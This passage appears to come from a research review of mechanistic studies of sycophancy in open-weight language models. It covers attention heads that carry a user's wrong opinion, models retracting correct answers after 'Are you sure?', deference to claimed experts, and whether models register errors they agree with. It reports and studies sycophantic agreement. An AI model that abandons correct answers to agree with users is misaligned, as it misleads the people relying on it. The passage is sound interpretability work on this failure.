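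### Wrong answers from experts

Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, report that models lose the correct answer in late layers when the prompt includes a wrong opinion from someone other than the user. To questions from US medical licensing exams, they added a line saying that a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician thought a certain wrong answer was right. The physician's opinion reduced accuracy from about 60% to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The effect weakened with each step down in rank, although all four people named the same option.

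Joswin and colleagues used the logit lens to find the first layer from which the hinted answer stays ahead of the correct one by at least 0.05 in probability. It was layer 17 of 32 in Llama, 28 of 42 in Gemma and 29 of 36 in Qwen. *Not Just RLHF* (2026), which examines pressure in systems of several models, uses a similar measure, the onset layer, where the wrong answer first beats the correct one. Neither measure establishes that the correct answer had a real lead beforehand. In Llama it may have had little lead, because the crossover comes at about the depth where the curves in the experiment by Wang and colleagues first diverge.

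Joswin and colleagues trained linear and nonlinear probes to identify the correct letter in neutral runs, then applied them to runs with a hint. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy dropped from above 90% to about 5% after layer 28. *Not Just RLHF* explains that if the signal had only faded, accuracy would have fallen to 25%, the rate for guessing among four letters. The lower accuracy means that the pattern for a wrong letter has replaced the pattern for the correct one. Before that layer, the probes could decode the correct letter in the same runs that later produced the wrong one. Where Gemma resisted the hint, the probes remained accurate.

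The paper calls this the erasure of knowledge, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The probes were trained only on neutral runs, so they would miss a correct answer that the model represented in a different format because of the hint. Testing for that would require new probes trained on runs with a hint. The hint also can't erase what the model computed at the positions of the question and the options, because these come before the hint and each position depends only on the text up to that point. The vectors there are identical with and without the hint, and they are still available when the model gives the wrong answer.

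Another experiment shows how much of the change is in place by the crossover. For each question, Joswin and colleagues subtracted the neutral vector at the last position from the vector in the physician's run, then added the difference to the neutral run. This reproduces the physician's vector, so it amounts to activation patching at that layer. It switched 63% to 82% of the answers to the hinted letter. Adding the average difference over all questions had no more effect than adding a random vector, and they conclude that the model has no general signal for trusting authority. But the hinted letter varies from question to question, so averaging would cancel the part that represents it even if the model did have a general signal of deference.

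### Expertise and the wording of the opinion

The results on rank contradict Wang and colleagues, who found that a user's claimed expertise made almost no difference. Their users claimed one of three levels of expertise, such as novice in statistics or expert in algebra, and the effect stayed within 4.4% for any given model. The vectors for the three levels also overlapped in a two-dimensional projection, so Wang and colleagues infer that the models do not encode expertise at all. Such a projection keeps only the largest differences, so a linear probe might still have told the levels apart.

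*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested eleven models on exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, and found that the higher the rank of the person endorsing an answer, the more the endorsement influenced the models. On one medical dataset, a wrong answer from a first-year student lowered the accuracy of a DeepSeek-R1 model by 1.9 percentage points, while one from a physician lowered it by 35.6. A correct answer from the physician raised it by 38.1. The model responded more strongly to experts whether they were right or wrong, as the changed-belief account would predict.

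Joswin and colleagues suggest three reasons for the disagreement. Models may give more weight to recognised titles than to descriptions of skill. The expertise in the earlier experiment was often unrelated to the question. Models may also discount what users say about themselves, but not a report about someone else.

The appendix to the earlier paper supports the last of these. Wang and colleagues also tested third-person wording ("A researcher in quantum computing... and they believe"), which reduced agreement by 13.6% on average compared with the first person. With this wording, expertise affected some models' agreement. Llama agreed with beginners on 23.9% of questions and with advanced experts on 35.3%, and Qwen's rate rose from 23.5% to 34.1%. In the first person, both models agreed slightly less with experts than with beginners. The claim that expertise has no effect therefore holds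 at most when users describe themselves.

### Middle layers that favour the wrong answer

Reading a model's middle layers as its real opinion assumes that the later layers only spoil it. They can also do the opposite. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, used 278 pairs of short prompts that differ in one detail, often a negation. An illustrative pair would be "The door is open" and "The door is not open", each followed by a choice between "open" and "closed". At each layer, Deng took the logit of one answer minus the logit of the other, and subtracted the result for the second prompt from the result for the first:

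DiD(*l*) = margin₁(*l*) − margin₂(*l*).

This "difference in differences" cancels any general preference for either word. If the final margin for "open" is 3 after the first prompt and −3 after the second, the difference is 6. If the margins at a middle layer are 0.5 and 1, the difference there is −0.5, which means adding "not" made "open" more likely.

Deng found such dips in the wrong direction across 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, although their final answers were right on at least 97% of pairs. When Deng copied a vector from the middle layers into an unrelated prompt, it pushed the model towards the wrong word. Removing the contribution of the last 15% of layers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lowered accuracy only from 98% to 95%, but the new errors fell on the pairs with deep dips. Answers changed on 11% of pairs in the third with the deepest dips and on none in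 the third with the shallowest. If we treated the middle layers as showing what a model sincerely believes, these models would count as believing falsehoods while stating truths, even though nobody had put them under pressure.

Deng also warns that the logit lens exaggerated the dip in Llama-3-8B about thirtyfold, showing 0.72 where the copying test showed 0.023. Much of the evidence on wrong opinions comes from applying the same lens to the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, so a small mid-layer lead in that model needs to be confirmed by intervention.

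The logit lens can also show a difference several layers after it appears in the model's internal vectors. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, told Gemma-2-9B to play people who agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict, and placed each role in 948 socially awkward situations. They describe three stages. The internal vectors for the three roles were furthest apart at layer 18. Removing the directions specific to a role had little effect at that layer and the most effect at layer 22 or 26, depending on the role. The logit lens showed almost no difference from a neutral role until layer 23, and the difference was largest at layers 32 and 33.

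These are again comparisons between runs, and the runs had different instructions. The situations had no correct answer for the model to abandon, so the three stages are not evidence of truth giving way to falsehood. The effect was also small. Even at its peak, removing a role's directions had only about 6% of the effect of wiping out the layer. Still, the results show that vectors can differ several layers before the difference is visible through the lens. Likewise, the split around layers 16 to 19 in Llama marks where the opinion's effect becomes readable as a letter, and the opinion may have entered the computation well before that.

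### Where the truth came first

There is good evidence that models shift from preferring the correct answer to preferring a false one across the layers of the same runs, both when GPT-J is given false worked examples and when images are paired with contradictory text. For stated opinions, the best evidence comes from the medical questions, where the correct letter could be decoded from Gemma's vectors until about two thirds of the way through the network. However, the opinion in those questions was a third party's rather than the user's, and being able to decode the correct letter doesn't show that the model was about to give it.

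When a user simply says "I believe the answer is B", the layer readings favour redirected retrieval, because the correct answer does not gain a lead that later layers could override. The most direct test would be to measure the share of sycophantic runs in which the correct answer leads by a clear margin at some layer and then loses, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Joswin and colleagues report this figure. Even a share of zero would not settle whether the model represents Hydrogen as wrong, because the logit lens cannot show this.

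## How a stated opinion redirects the retrieval of an answer

The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable at the last position of the prompt, but not when the user's opinion starts to affect it. Chen and colleagues separated these two events by copying vectors between three versions of each question. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the opinion starts to reach the last position at about layer 12, before the model starts retrieving an answer at layer 17, and that it changes which answer the model retrieves.

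### Three runs of the same question

Each prompt ends with the start of a reply, "I believe the answer is (", so the next token is the model's answer letter. On the Helium question, the model answers D when the prompt is neutral and B when the user endorses Hydrogen.

The third run contains no opinion. It swaps the letters of these two options but leaves their texts in place, so Helium becomes option B. The model answers B again, which is now correct.

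Suppose the researchers copy the last position's vector from the neutral run into the opinion run at layer 14, and D becomes more likely. The neutral vector may already contain the answer D, or it may contain no answer yet and help only because it lacks the user's opinion. The label-swapped run is needed to tell these explanations apart. It has no opinion to remove, so the neutral vector can restore D there only if it already contains D. If copying at layer 14 restores D in the opinion run but has no effect in the label-swapped run, it must have worked by removing the opinion.

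Llama's results have this pattern. In the label-swapped run, the normalised logit difference (1 means full recovery) stays near 0 through layer 16 and jumps at layer 17. In the opinion run, it starts to rise around layer 12. Through layer 16, the patch stayed below half of full recovery on every label-swapped prompt, which suggests that the average isn't hiding a few questions on which the model retrieves its answer early. The last layer before retrieval is 16 in Llama, 17 in Mistral 7B and 27 in Gemma 2 9B.

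### Opinion heads and answer-retrieval heads

Chen and colleagues then patched the output of one attention head at a time to find which heads move the information. From layer 17 on, mostly the same heads mattered in the opinion run and the label-swapped run (a correlation of 0.85). Chen and colleagues call these answer-retrieval heads. Before layer 17, the correlation was just 0.26, and some heads, the opinion heads, had a large effect only in the opinion run.

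Linear probes on each head's output show that the answer-retrieval heads strongly encode the correct answer in the neutral run, but strongly encode the user's answer instead in the opinion run. The opinion heads strongly encode only the user's answer in the opinion run and neither answer in the neutral run.

A few opinion heads account for most of the effect in Llama. The analysis uses only questions on which the opinion changed the answer, so the model initially agrees with the user on 100% of them. Replacing the output of the four strongest opinion heads with their output from the neutral run reduced agreement to 13.5%. The signal is spread across more heads in Mistral and Gemma. Replacing the ten strongest heads reduced agreement to 18.6% in Mistral and 23.0% in Gemma.

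Ablation gave a similar result. Setting a single opinion head's output to zero raised Llama's accuracy in the opinion run from zero to as much as 44%, and lowered its accuracy in the neutral run by at most 6 percentage points. The largest gains from a single head were smaller in Mistral (16.0 points) and Gemma (17.8 points), where neutral accuracy fell by at most 4.9 and 5.3 points. Removing several heads from Llama together eliminated most of the sycophancy and kept neutral accuracy high, so the ablation had not simply damaged the model.

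However, neutral accuracy does not show whether the model can still accept a good correction. Shapira and colleagues tried a different intervention, setting to zero 1,000 weights that they had selected using only examples of sycophancy. The models also became less likely to accept correct answers from reliable sources. Removing the opinion heads could have the same drawback.

### A reference to the user's answer

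An opinion head could carry the user's answer ("Hydrogen") or a reference that the model must resolve later ("the option the user named"). Chen and colleagues tested this by copying a head's output between two unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion. Suppose the user's answer is Hydrogen in the first question and Sydney in the second. If the head carries "Hydrogen", copying its output into the second run should make the model more likely to answer "Hydrogen". If it carries only a reference, the copied output should lose most of its meaning, because the second prompt doesn't contain the opinion it refers to.

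Copying an answer-retrieval head made the first question's wrong answer substantially more likely. Copying an opinion head had only about a fifth of that effect, so opinion heads seem to carry mainly a reference. This also explains why the logit lens does not detect the opinion at layers 12 to 16.

Post-training strengthens the opinion heads but does not create them. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same as in the assistant. The assistant's ten strongest early heads had an average effect of 0.116 on the patching scale, compared with 0.051 for the same heads in the base model. For the late heads, the averages were 0.118 and 0.117. So a claim in the prompt can already influence a base model in this way, and post-training increases that influence without noticeably changing how the model retrieves answers.

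### Opinions in other forms

In the first experiments, the user's opinion named an answer by its letter. A head that only copies the letter "B" from the user's sentence would give the same results, so Chen and colleagues repeated the head-by-head patching with other kinds of prompt.

One test used open trivia questions, which have no answer letters, and the user suggested the model's next-best guess, which was wrong. In another, the model first answered a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then rejected that answer and proposed a different one. In the strictest test, the user described an option using none of its content words. For example, the user said they believed the answer was "the lightest and most abundant element, forming the bulk of stars" instead of naming hydrogen.

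The table compares the effects of Llama's early heads in these three tests with their effects in the original test. The last row, where the user objects without proposing an answer, uses the second-turn test for comparison instead.

| Form of pressure | Correlation between head effects | Shared heads among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Open question, wrong answer named | 0.85 | 8 |
| Wrong answer proposed in a second turn | 0.73 | 8 |
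| Wrong answer described but not named | 0.86 | 8 |
| "Are you sure?" | 0.27 | 4 |

The result for descriptions rules out simple copying, because the user's sentence contains neither the letter nor the words of the option. Chen and colleagues also checked whether the opinion heads were induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Seven of Llama's 1,024 heads met both criteria for induction heads, and none was among the ten opinion heads.

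### "Are you sure?"

When the user says only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the opinion heads have no proposed answer to refer to. Llama still changed its answer on 38.6% of the questions it had shown it could answer, about as often as when the user named a wrong option (32.8%). Mistral changed its answer on 10.7%, and Gemma on 0.8%, which was too few cases to analyse for Gemma.

Chen and colleagues found that this pushback involves a largely different set of early heads. They replaced each head's output after the objection with its output from just before the model first answered. For some heads, this moved the model back towards the correct answer, so their normal output after the objection must favour changing the answer. Yet probes showed that several of these heads strongly encode the correct answer at that point. Chen and colleagues infer that the heads suppress the correct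 answer, which allows another option to score higher. The patching score alone cannot confirm this, because it would change in the same way if the heads promoted the other option instead.

On this interpretation, the correct answer is present in the model while it produces a false one, which looks more like an override than anything in the opinion runs. But the model has already written "(D)" in its first reply, so the heads may simply be reading that letter from the conversation. The researchers used only conversations that began with a correct answer, so the correct answer was always the one the model had already written. This makes the result weaker evidence of stored knowledge than finding the correct answer in a run where nobody has stated it. A conversation with a wrong first reply could help separate the two possibilities, because heads that encode whatever the model wrote first should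 then encode the wrong answer.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same objection in two smaller models, Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B, which wrote full answers to questions about common misconceptions. They trained probes to classify conversations by whether the model retracted or kept a correct answer. At layer 15 of Gemma, a probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate. The example conversations differ in the model's second reply, which either apologises or holds firm, so some of this accuracy may come from the wording of that reply.

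In a more informative experiment, they used the probe direction for each of the most predictive heads to shift that head's output away from retraction. The share of correct answers that the model retracted fell from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama, but only from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma. In both models, the learned directions reduced retraction more than random directions in the heads, which lowered Llama's rate to 42.7% and raised Gemma's to 45.1%. The same method worked less well on the residual stream, even though the probe there was nearly perfect.

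The most predictive heads attend mainly to the user's objection and to the model's own apology, while the least predictive heads spread their attention over the whole conversation. An apology could contribute to the retraction because it becomes part of the model's context, but it does not make the retraction inevitable. Before the intervention, Gemma produced an apology and the false claim that *Stegosaurus* lived closer in time to *T. rex* than *T. rex* did to humans. After the intervention, Gemma still produced an apology ("You are absolutely correct to question me!") but kept its correct answer.

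Genadi and colleagues also steered Gemma along a direction that earlier research had linked to truthful answers. Its first and second answers both became more accurate, but Gemma retracted correct answers about as often as before. Making a model more accurate may therefore do little to stop it from giving in to users.

### How persuasive text changes what a head attends to

The opinion experiments show that answer-retrieval heads retrieve the wrong option, but not how a head switches from one option to another. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines this switch using longer attempts at persuasion, in which the user argued for a wrong option with an appeal to logic, credibility or emotion before listing the options. Although the models were instructed to put factual accuracy above agreement, the appeals led to a wrong answer on questions they otherwise answered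 correctly in 34% of cases for Gemma 3 12B and 63% for OLMo 2 7B, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 4B in between.

In Llama 3 8B, replacing the output of one head in layer 17 with its output from the neutral run raised the probability of the correct answer by 47.3 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 points for the next most effective head. Retrieval begins in the same layer in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B.

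An attention head computes a match score *s*ⱼ between the last position and each earlier position *j*, gives position *j* a weight proportional to exp(*s*ⱼ), and copies information from the positions in proportion to their weights. The pressure could alter either the weights or the information that the head copies. When Sun and colleagues restored only the weights from the neutral run, the correct answer gained 42.1 points, 89% of the full effect. The head mostly copies whichever option it attends to, and the persuasive text makes it attend to the wrong one.

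They also found that a single number at each option, which they call the routing feature, largely determines where the head attends. The match score is approximately

*s*ⱼ ≈ *c* · *f*ⱼ,

where *f*ⱼ is the routing feature at option *j* and *c* is a positive number shared by all the options. Suppose *c* is 1, and the feature is 3 at Helium and 1 at Hydrogen. The head then gives Helium exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as Hydrogen. If an argument for Hydrogen raises its feature to 5, the ratio reverses. Nothing has to erase Helium or reduce its score for the head to copy Hydrogen. When the researchers raised the feature's contribution at an option of their choice, the models chose that option more often.

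Heads in earlier layers attend to keywords in the argument and change the routing feature at the options, whereas the opinion heads that Chen and colleagues found act at the last position. The order of the text may explain some of the difference. An argument placed before the options can change the vectors there. In Chen and colleagues' base-model test, the claim came after the options, so it could affect the answer only through later positions. In both cases, an early signal about the favoured option influences the heads that retrieve the answer.

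The same heads also respond to good evidence. Sun and colleagues used questions that could not be answered without an extra passage. They copied the output of Llama's layer 17 head from the run with the passage into the run without it. This alone changed the answer from "cannot be determined" to the correct one on 44.6% of the questions. The head is therefore part of how the model normally chooses an answer from its context, and persuasion changes the answer through this same head.

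### A single weight matrix

Noël, in *Belief Without Justification* (2026), traces sycophancy to the MLP, a part of each layer that is separate from the attention heads and uses large weight matrices to process one position at a time. In ten of eleven open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, Noël found that sycophancy depended on the input direction that a single MLP matrix amplified most. Weakening that direction reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it increased sycophancy by 18 points on otherwise neutral prompts.

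Sun and colleagues, by contrast, found that MLPs contributed much less than a few attention heads. Both results could be correct because the two methods measure different things. Noël changed a weight matrix, which affects every run, whereas patching would miss a matrix that does the same thing in the neutral and the pressured run.

In *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, Noël reports that strongly weakening the direction can also reduce the model's other abilities, although one small model, Gemma 4 E2B, became less sycophantic and better at reasoning. The method failed on only one of the eleven models, Mistral 7B, where sycophancy did not depend on one dominant direction. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the opinion signal is spread over more heads in Mistral than in Llama, but they found the same in Gemma 2 9B.

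### Redirected retrieval or override

When the user names or describes a wrong answer, the evidence favours the view that the opinion redirects retrieval rather than overriding an answer the model has already retrieved. If the model had first retrieved Helium, the correct answer, and then overridden it, Helium should have appeared at the last token position before the opinion took effect there. In Llama, the opinion's signal reaches that position about five layers before any answer does. The attention heads that would have retrieved Helium instead retrieve Hydrogen, the answer the user suggested, and blocking the signal often restores Helium.

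The model could still carry a separate signal that the user is wrong. Chen and colleagues trained their probes to identify answers, and such probes can miss a signal that means only "this claim is false". Pandey reports attention heads that carry such a signal. Chen and colleagues suggest that those heads track truth rather than the opinion, because Pandey found them by comparing correct opinions with incorrect ones. A model could have both heads that track truth and heads that track the opinion, and so redirect its retrieval while also representing that the opinion is wrong.

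Sun and colleagues found possible evidence that a model still represents the correct answer when a user argues for a wrong one. Linear probes could distinguish the correct option from the promoted one in the vectors at the options' positions. A small trained correction to the attention heads that use those vectors raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points. But a probe can separate the two options by detecting which one the user argued for, without any information about which is true. The correction might likewise depend only on what the user promotes, by making the heads ignore that option.

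Chen and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they left out questions that require several steps of calculation. Their prompts also began the model's reply for it, so the model had to give a letter and could not object or reason first. Most importantly, they analysed only questions on which a stated opinion changed the model's answer. For Llama, these were about a third of the questions it could answer, even though a question counted if an opinion favouring any one of its three wrong options had this effect. On the other two thirds, the opinion heads may carry a weaker signal, or they may carry the same signal without it redirecting retrieval. Comparing those heads between the two groups of questions would show which.

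## Whether the model registers the error it agrees with

Identifying the heads that carry a user's opinion does not establish whether the model also registers that opinion as wrong. Pandey tested for this in twelve open-weight models from five developers, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and concluded that "they register the error and agree anyway". The experiments show that many attention heads respond to a user's false claim much as they respond to a false statement with no user involved. In most of the models tested, these heads also help the model disagree, but there is much less evidence about what they do when the model agrees with the user.

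### The same heads for users' claims and isolated statements

Pandey split 400 trivia questions, each with a correct and a wrong answer, into two halves. In one half, a user says they believe one of the answers, such as Sydney or Canberra as Australia's capital, and asks "Am I correct?" In the other half, the model judges whether a statement that nobody has endorsed is true or false. The halves share no questions, so an attention head cannot rank highly in both just by responding to particular names.

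To rank the heads, Pandey averaged each head's output at the last position over the prompts with a wrong answer, subtracted the average over those with a correct answer, and took the length of the difference:

importance = ‖*ō*_wrong − *ō*_correct‖.

Suppose a head's average output, reduced to two numbers, is (3, 5) when the user is wrong and (0, 1) when the user is right. The difference is (3, 4), and the head's importance is the length of that vector, 5. A head that only copies whatever the user endorses scores low, because the endorsed names vary from question to question and largely average out.

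Pandey then compared the top heads for the two tasks. In a model with *N* heads, each list contains the top √*N*, rounded up, so two random lists would have about one head in common. Gemma-2-2B has 208 heads, and its two lists of 15 share 13 (87%), the largest overlap among the twelve models. The smallest was 40%, in Phi-4, and the median was 67%. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task in Gemma with one that did not depend on correctness, the overlap fell to 5 of 15. That is still above chance, so part of the original overlap reflects heads used in many tasks.

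This ranking measures how much a head's output changes, not whether the change affects the answer, so Pandey also patched heads one at a time in three small models and ranked them by their effect. The top 15 heads for each task had 10 in common in Gemma-2-2B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only 3 in Llama-3.1-8B. About 0.2 would be expected by chance, so even 3 is more than coincidence, but it is much weaker evidence than the overlap of 21 out of 32 from the first method in the same model. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4, Pandey also used path patching, which restores one connection between components at a time. The connections' effects on the two tasks correlated at 0.993 in both models.

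### Silencing the shared heads

Setting the output of the 13 shared heads to zero in Gemma-2-2B raised the model's agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%. Its accuracy on isolated statements changed little, from 69% to 70%.

Silencing these heads made Gemma agree more often, which suggests that they normally reduce agreement rather than produce it. On at least 53 of every 100 wrong claims, Gemma disagreed when the heads were active and agreed when they were silenced. Pandey also applied Gemma's output step to the direction common to both tasks. The end that corresponds to a wrong claim favoured words such as "none" and "nothing", while the opposite end favoured "yes" and "agreed". These results fit the override account, which requires an error signal that pushes towards disagreement and that a stronger push towards agreement could outweigh.

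Pandey ran a similar test on six models, measuring how far silencing the heads in the shared set moved the logits towards agreement. The control heads were outside that set but had output weights of the same size.

| Model | Shared heads | Shift from silencing shared heads | Shift from silencing control heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | +3.91 | +0.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 24 | +0.45 | +0.31 |
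| Qwen3-8B | 25 | −1.64 | −0.01 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 23 | +8.47 | +2.98 |
| Phi-4 | 16 | +0.99 | −0.56 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51 | +4.60 | +0.17 |

The shift was towards agreement in five of the six models, although in Mistral-7B it was only slightly larger than for the control heads. In Qwen3-8B, agreement with wrong users instead fell by 61 percentage points, so the shared heads in that model do not simply suppress agreement.

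Gemma's stable accuracy shows that silencing the heads did not broadly damage the model, but it also makes it less clear that these heads detect errors. Pandey selected them partly because they respond to false statements judged alone, yet Gemma classifies such statements just as accurately without them. The heads may relay a signal computed elsewhere in the model, or Gemma may have other ways to compute it. Qwen3-8B's accuracy also stayed the same, but at 50%, the level expected from guessing.

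Accuracy on true-or-false statements also doesn't show whether Gemma with these heads silenced can still tell right users from wrong ones when they ask "Am I correct?" If the heads make the model more likely to disagree in general, silencing them would raise agreement with everyone. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, shows why an intervention needs testing on correct claims too. Buchan computed the average difference between Llama-3-8B's internal vectors before disagreeing and before agreeing, then added it to the model's vectors to make it less sycophantic. On topics where the model had agreed with both of two opposite opinions, such as preferring cats and preferring dogs, agreement fell by 89%. But agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, also fell by 14%. Testing only false facts would have missed this drop, because the model rarely agreed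 with those even before the change.

Buchan also found that the two kinds of agreement produced distinguishable patterns inside the model, although the added direction affected both. Researchers therefore cannot always control a difference that they can detect in the vectors. To learn whether this applies to Gemma, they would need to compare how often it agrees with correct users before and after silencing.

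### Weaker effects at 70 billion parameters

In the largest Llama models, the shared heads appear less necessary. Pandey replaced the output of all 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their average output. Agreement with wrong users rose by 3.5 percentage points (confidence interval −10 to +17), and this change was indistinguishable from the effect of replacing random heads. In Llama-3.3-70B, the same procedure raised agreement by 3 points.

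Pandey attributes the first result to redundancy, since the 57 heads are only about 1% of the model's 5,120 and others may serve the same function. For Llama-3.3-70B, Pandey argues that there was little room for a change because the model agreed with only 3.5% of wrong claims to begin with. But the predicted change is an increase, and the rate could have risen by more than 96 points.

The results may depend on how the heads are ablated. Replacing a head's output with its average removes whatever varies from prompt to prompt, including any signal that distinguishes wrong claims from correct ones. Setting the output to zero also removes the part that is the same for every prompt. In Llama-3.3-70B, zeroing moved the logits considerably, while averaging barely changed the rate of agreement. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing cut agreement by 61 points, while averaging had no effect. Some of the effect of zeroing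 may therefore come from removing the constant part of the output rather than an error signal. This is less of a concern for Gemma-2-2B, where averaging also had a clear effect.

Two other interventions did work at 70 billion parameters. Copying the shared heads' outputs from runs with a correct user into runs with a wrong one closed about 13% of the logit gap between them, whereas copying random heads closed less than 1%. Pandey also removed a whole direction from the residual stream. If *d* is the direction that separates wrong from correct users, scaled to length 1, each vector *x* becomes

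*x*′ = *x* − (*x*·*d*)*d*.

This raised agreement by 10.5 points in Llama-3.1-70B and by 27 points in Llama-3.3-70B. Other heads can write along the same direction, so the result is stronger evidence that the signal matters than that these particular heads do. Pandey claims that the shared heads in these models are sufficient to affect agreement but not uniquely necessary.

### Before and after training

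Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B share pretrained weights but differ in post-training. Agreement with wrong users fell from 39% in Llama 3.1 to 3.5% in Llama 3.3, while the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Pandey infers that the newer training weakened the route to agreement but left error detection in place.

The effect of removing the direction grew from 10.5 to 27 points, which fits this interpretation. Llama 3.3 disagreed with more wrong claims to begin with, so its disagreement could fall further, but the effect also grew as a share of the wrong claims each model had disagreed with, from about 17% to 28%. But the count of shared heads would stay the same even if every head's error signal doubled in strength, so the comparison cannot rule out that the new training also made the model better at detecting errors.

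In a second pair of models, Mistral-7B and its further-trained descendant Zephyr-7B, sycophancy instead rose by a factor of 3.6. The correlation between the head rankings for the two tasks barely changed (0.846 and 0.848). Sycophancy can apparently rise or fall without much change in which heads respond to errors.

These released models differ in many aspects of their training, so Pandey also ran a controlled experiment on Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model directly on pairs of replies with one marked as preferred. In half of the 1,000 pairs, the user was wrong and the preferred reply corrected them. In the other half, the user was right and the preferred reply agreed, so a model could not do well by always disagreeing. Pandey trained control models on the same prompts but chose the preferred reply at random.

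On new questions, the training cut Mistral's agreement with wrong users from 28% to 2% and Gemma's from 52% to 28%. Pandey then trained a probe to tell wrong users from correct ones and tested it on isolated statements. Its AUROC was 0.844 in the original Mistral, 0.836 after the training and 0.843 in the control. In Gemma the figures were 0.674, 0.648 and 0.676. All the changes were within the 0.05 margin Pandey had set in advance. The training therefore greatly reduced the models' agreement with wrong users but barely changed the probe's performance. The signal was weak in Gemma at the layer Pandey used, although a probe at a later layer reached 0.83. Ying and colleagues tested the reverse, applying truth probes to sycophancy, and found that they transferred poorly.

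A thousand training examples can hardly have taught the models the answers to new questions, so the training must have drawn on knowledge already in the weights. But that does not show that the original models registered the error when they agreed with the user. The training could just as well have worked by stopping the user's opinion from redirecting the models' search for an answer.

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) independently checked how post-training affects existing attention heads. They studied heads that make a model follow a hint towards a wrong option, such as a user's suggestion or a fake earlier answer attributed to the model. Copying the base model's query and output weights for these heads into an assistant barely changed how often it followed hints. Training a base Llama model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, made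 it follow hints in chat format at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, strengthened the effect of hints in 12 of 13 comparisons. In two models, Gupta and colleagues swapped the attention patterns of six middle layers between the versions from before and after this stage. When the hint was a suggested answer, the swap moved its effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level. Their results agree with Pandey's that post-training mostly changes how strongly a model uses heads it already has. But the heads they studied carry the hint, not a signal that the hint is wrong.

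### Tracking the truth or tracking the user

Pandey's ranking method supports the objection by Chen and colleagues that the heads track truth rather than the user's opinion. The user states a belief in both kinds of prompt, so subtracting one average from the other cancels any response to the mere presence of an opinion. The difference between a true claim and a false one remains, and the task with isolated statements measures the same difference. On this view, the overlap shows that a model evaluates a claim in much the same way whether or not a user endorses it.

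The objection undermines the description of these heads as a circuit that produces sycophancy, but it is less of a problem for the override account, because the opinion heads could push the model towards agreement while Pandey's heads push against it.

The heads respond to more than factual errors. Pandey also tested contested claims with no correct answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. In five models, many of the same heads ranked highly, but their outputs pointed in a different direction. Pandey compared directions using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Between factual sycophancy and isolated falsehoods, the average cosine per head ranged from 0.43 to 0.81 across models. Between opinions and factual errors, its absolute value was below 0.14. Silencing the heads common to all three tasks changed agreement with opinions only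 slightly, and the sign of the change varied between models.

A head can therefore contribute to two tasks while carrying unrelated information in each, so the 67% overlap is weak evidence of a shared error signal unless the heads also write in similar directions on both tasks. The directions match well in Gemma-2-2B, where all of the top 20 heads had a cosine similarity above 0.5. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 7 of the top 20 did, and some wrote in opposing directions.

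### The trials on which the model agreed

The conclusion that models "register the error and agree anyway" is about cases where they agree. But Pandey averaged the error signal over all prompts in which the user was wrong, whether or not the model agreed, and most of the models usually resisted. In the tests with a baseline, Phi-4 agreed with 1% of wrong claims, Llama-3.3-70B with 3.5%, Gemma-2-27B with about 10% and Gemma-2-2B with 28%.

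The table uses Gemma-2-2B's 28% and invented signal strengths to show why the average is not enough to determine whether the model registers the error it agrees with. A correct claim has a signal of 0.

| What happens when the model agrees | Signal when it resists | Signal when it agrees | Average over all wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error registered and outweighed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Error registered weakly | 1 | 0.5 | 0.86 |
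| Error not registered | 1 | 0 | 0.72 |

Wrong claims stand out clearly from correct ones in every row, so a search for heads or directions based on averages would succeed in all three cases. The silencing experiment has the same limitation because it can add agreement only on claims the model had resisted. The jump to 81% therefore shows that the signal matters on those claims. Pandey's logit-lens comparison separates the runs that ended in agreement from the rest, but it does not measure the error signal.

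A model may sometimes agree with a false claim because it does not know the claim is false. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) therefore uses only facts for which a model accepts the true statement and rejects the false one. Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on isolated statements was 69%, the score expected from a model that knew 38% of the facts and guessed on the rest. It accepted 28% of the wrong claims, and if it was guessing that often, all of these could concern facts it did not know, so it would have had no error to register.

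The Qwen3-8B results come closest to supplying the missing measurement, because the model agreed with every wrong claim in the held-out set. If it did the same on the similar prompts Pandey used to train its probe, the probe learned to tell wrong users from correct ones in runs that nearly all ended in agreement. The probe then separated true from false isolated statements with an AUROC of 0.85, which suggests that information about the error was decodable while the model agreed. However, Qwen3-8B also agreed with every contested opinion and did no better than chance on true-or-false questions, so it may have been giving the same reply to everything. Silencing its shared heads reduced agreement, so nothing indicates that the information pushed the model towards disagreement.

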